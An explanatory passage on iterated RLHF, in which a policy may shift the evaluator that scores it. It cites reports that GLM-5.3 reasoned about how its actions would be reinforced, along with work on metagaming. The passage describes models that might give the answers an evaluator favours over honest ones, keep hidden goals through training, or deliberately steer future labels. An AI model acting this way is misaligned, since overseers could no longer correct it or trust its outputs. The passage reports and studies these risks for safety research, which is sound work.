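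Longer tasks weaken the protection. If a developer updated its models as often as Cursor does and a task ran for a day, an updated evaluator might score the end of the task. The policy could then in principle be rewarded for having shifted that evaluator in its favor. Restarting each round from the original policy helps a little because it discards whatever the previous policy learned about steering the evaluator, but that policy's labeled answers remain in the data used to retrain the evaluator.

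A policy might also plan across updates without being rewarded for it, if it had goals it wanted to protect and understood how training would change it.

### Models that reason about their own training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports reasoning of this sort in the language model GLM-5.3. Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, published the finding in October 2026, after the researchers noticed the reasoning in transcripts from standard tests. The model sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The tests did not mention training, and the researchers had not tried to elicit the behavior.

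They say it happened "occasionally" and give no rate. The goals the model was protecting also appeared to match what its developers wanted, so in these examples the reasoning favored good behavior. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals and pursue them after release.

The cause is also uncertain. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming" during reinforcement learning. Metagaming is reasoning about the test or training task itself and what it rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had already described it in March 2026 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The version of that post on OpenAI's site reports that such reasoning became so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether a model believed it was in training. A model could also correctly recognize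 a safety test but guess wrongly which behavior the test rewarded. Written reasoning about training is therefore weak evidence of a settled plan.

Such reasoning could affect the answers that the evaluator scores. Suppose a model believes one answer is right but expects the evaluator to favor another. It might give the favored answer, reasoning that a low score for the right one would train it to be less honest.

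Nobody could tell the motive from the answer alone, because a model aiming only for a high score would give the same one. Whatever the motive, retraining on labels for such answers would teach the evaluator about staged behavior instead of the model's normal behavior. One such answer would hardly affect a dataset of thousands of comparisons, but a consistent habit of giving them would.

None of this is feedback tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it, because the reasoning concerns how training will change the policy. A policy could act on the same reasoning under a frozen evaluator. To steer the evaluator, it would also have to choose answers for their effect on future labels. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also points to evidence that models sometimes adjust their behavior to its effect on later versions of themselves, but that too concerns the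 policy rather than the evaluator.

For now, the more likely danger is unplanned steering, where answers that please the labelers also shift the standard. Planned steering seems possible, but there is little evidence for it. Højmark and Newman urge developers to look for update-aware reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model. The timing matters even more for iterated RLHF because, by the time anyone tests the finished model, earlier versions have already supplied much of its evaluator's training data.
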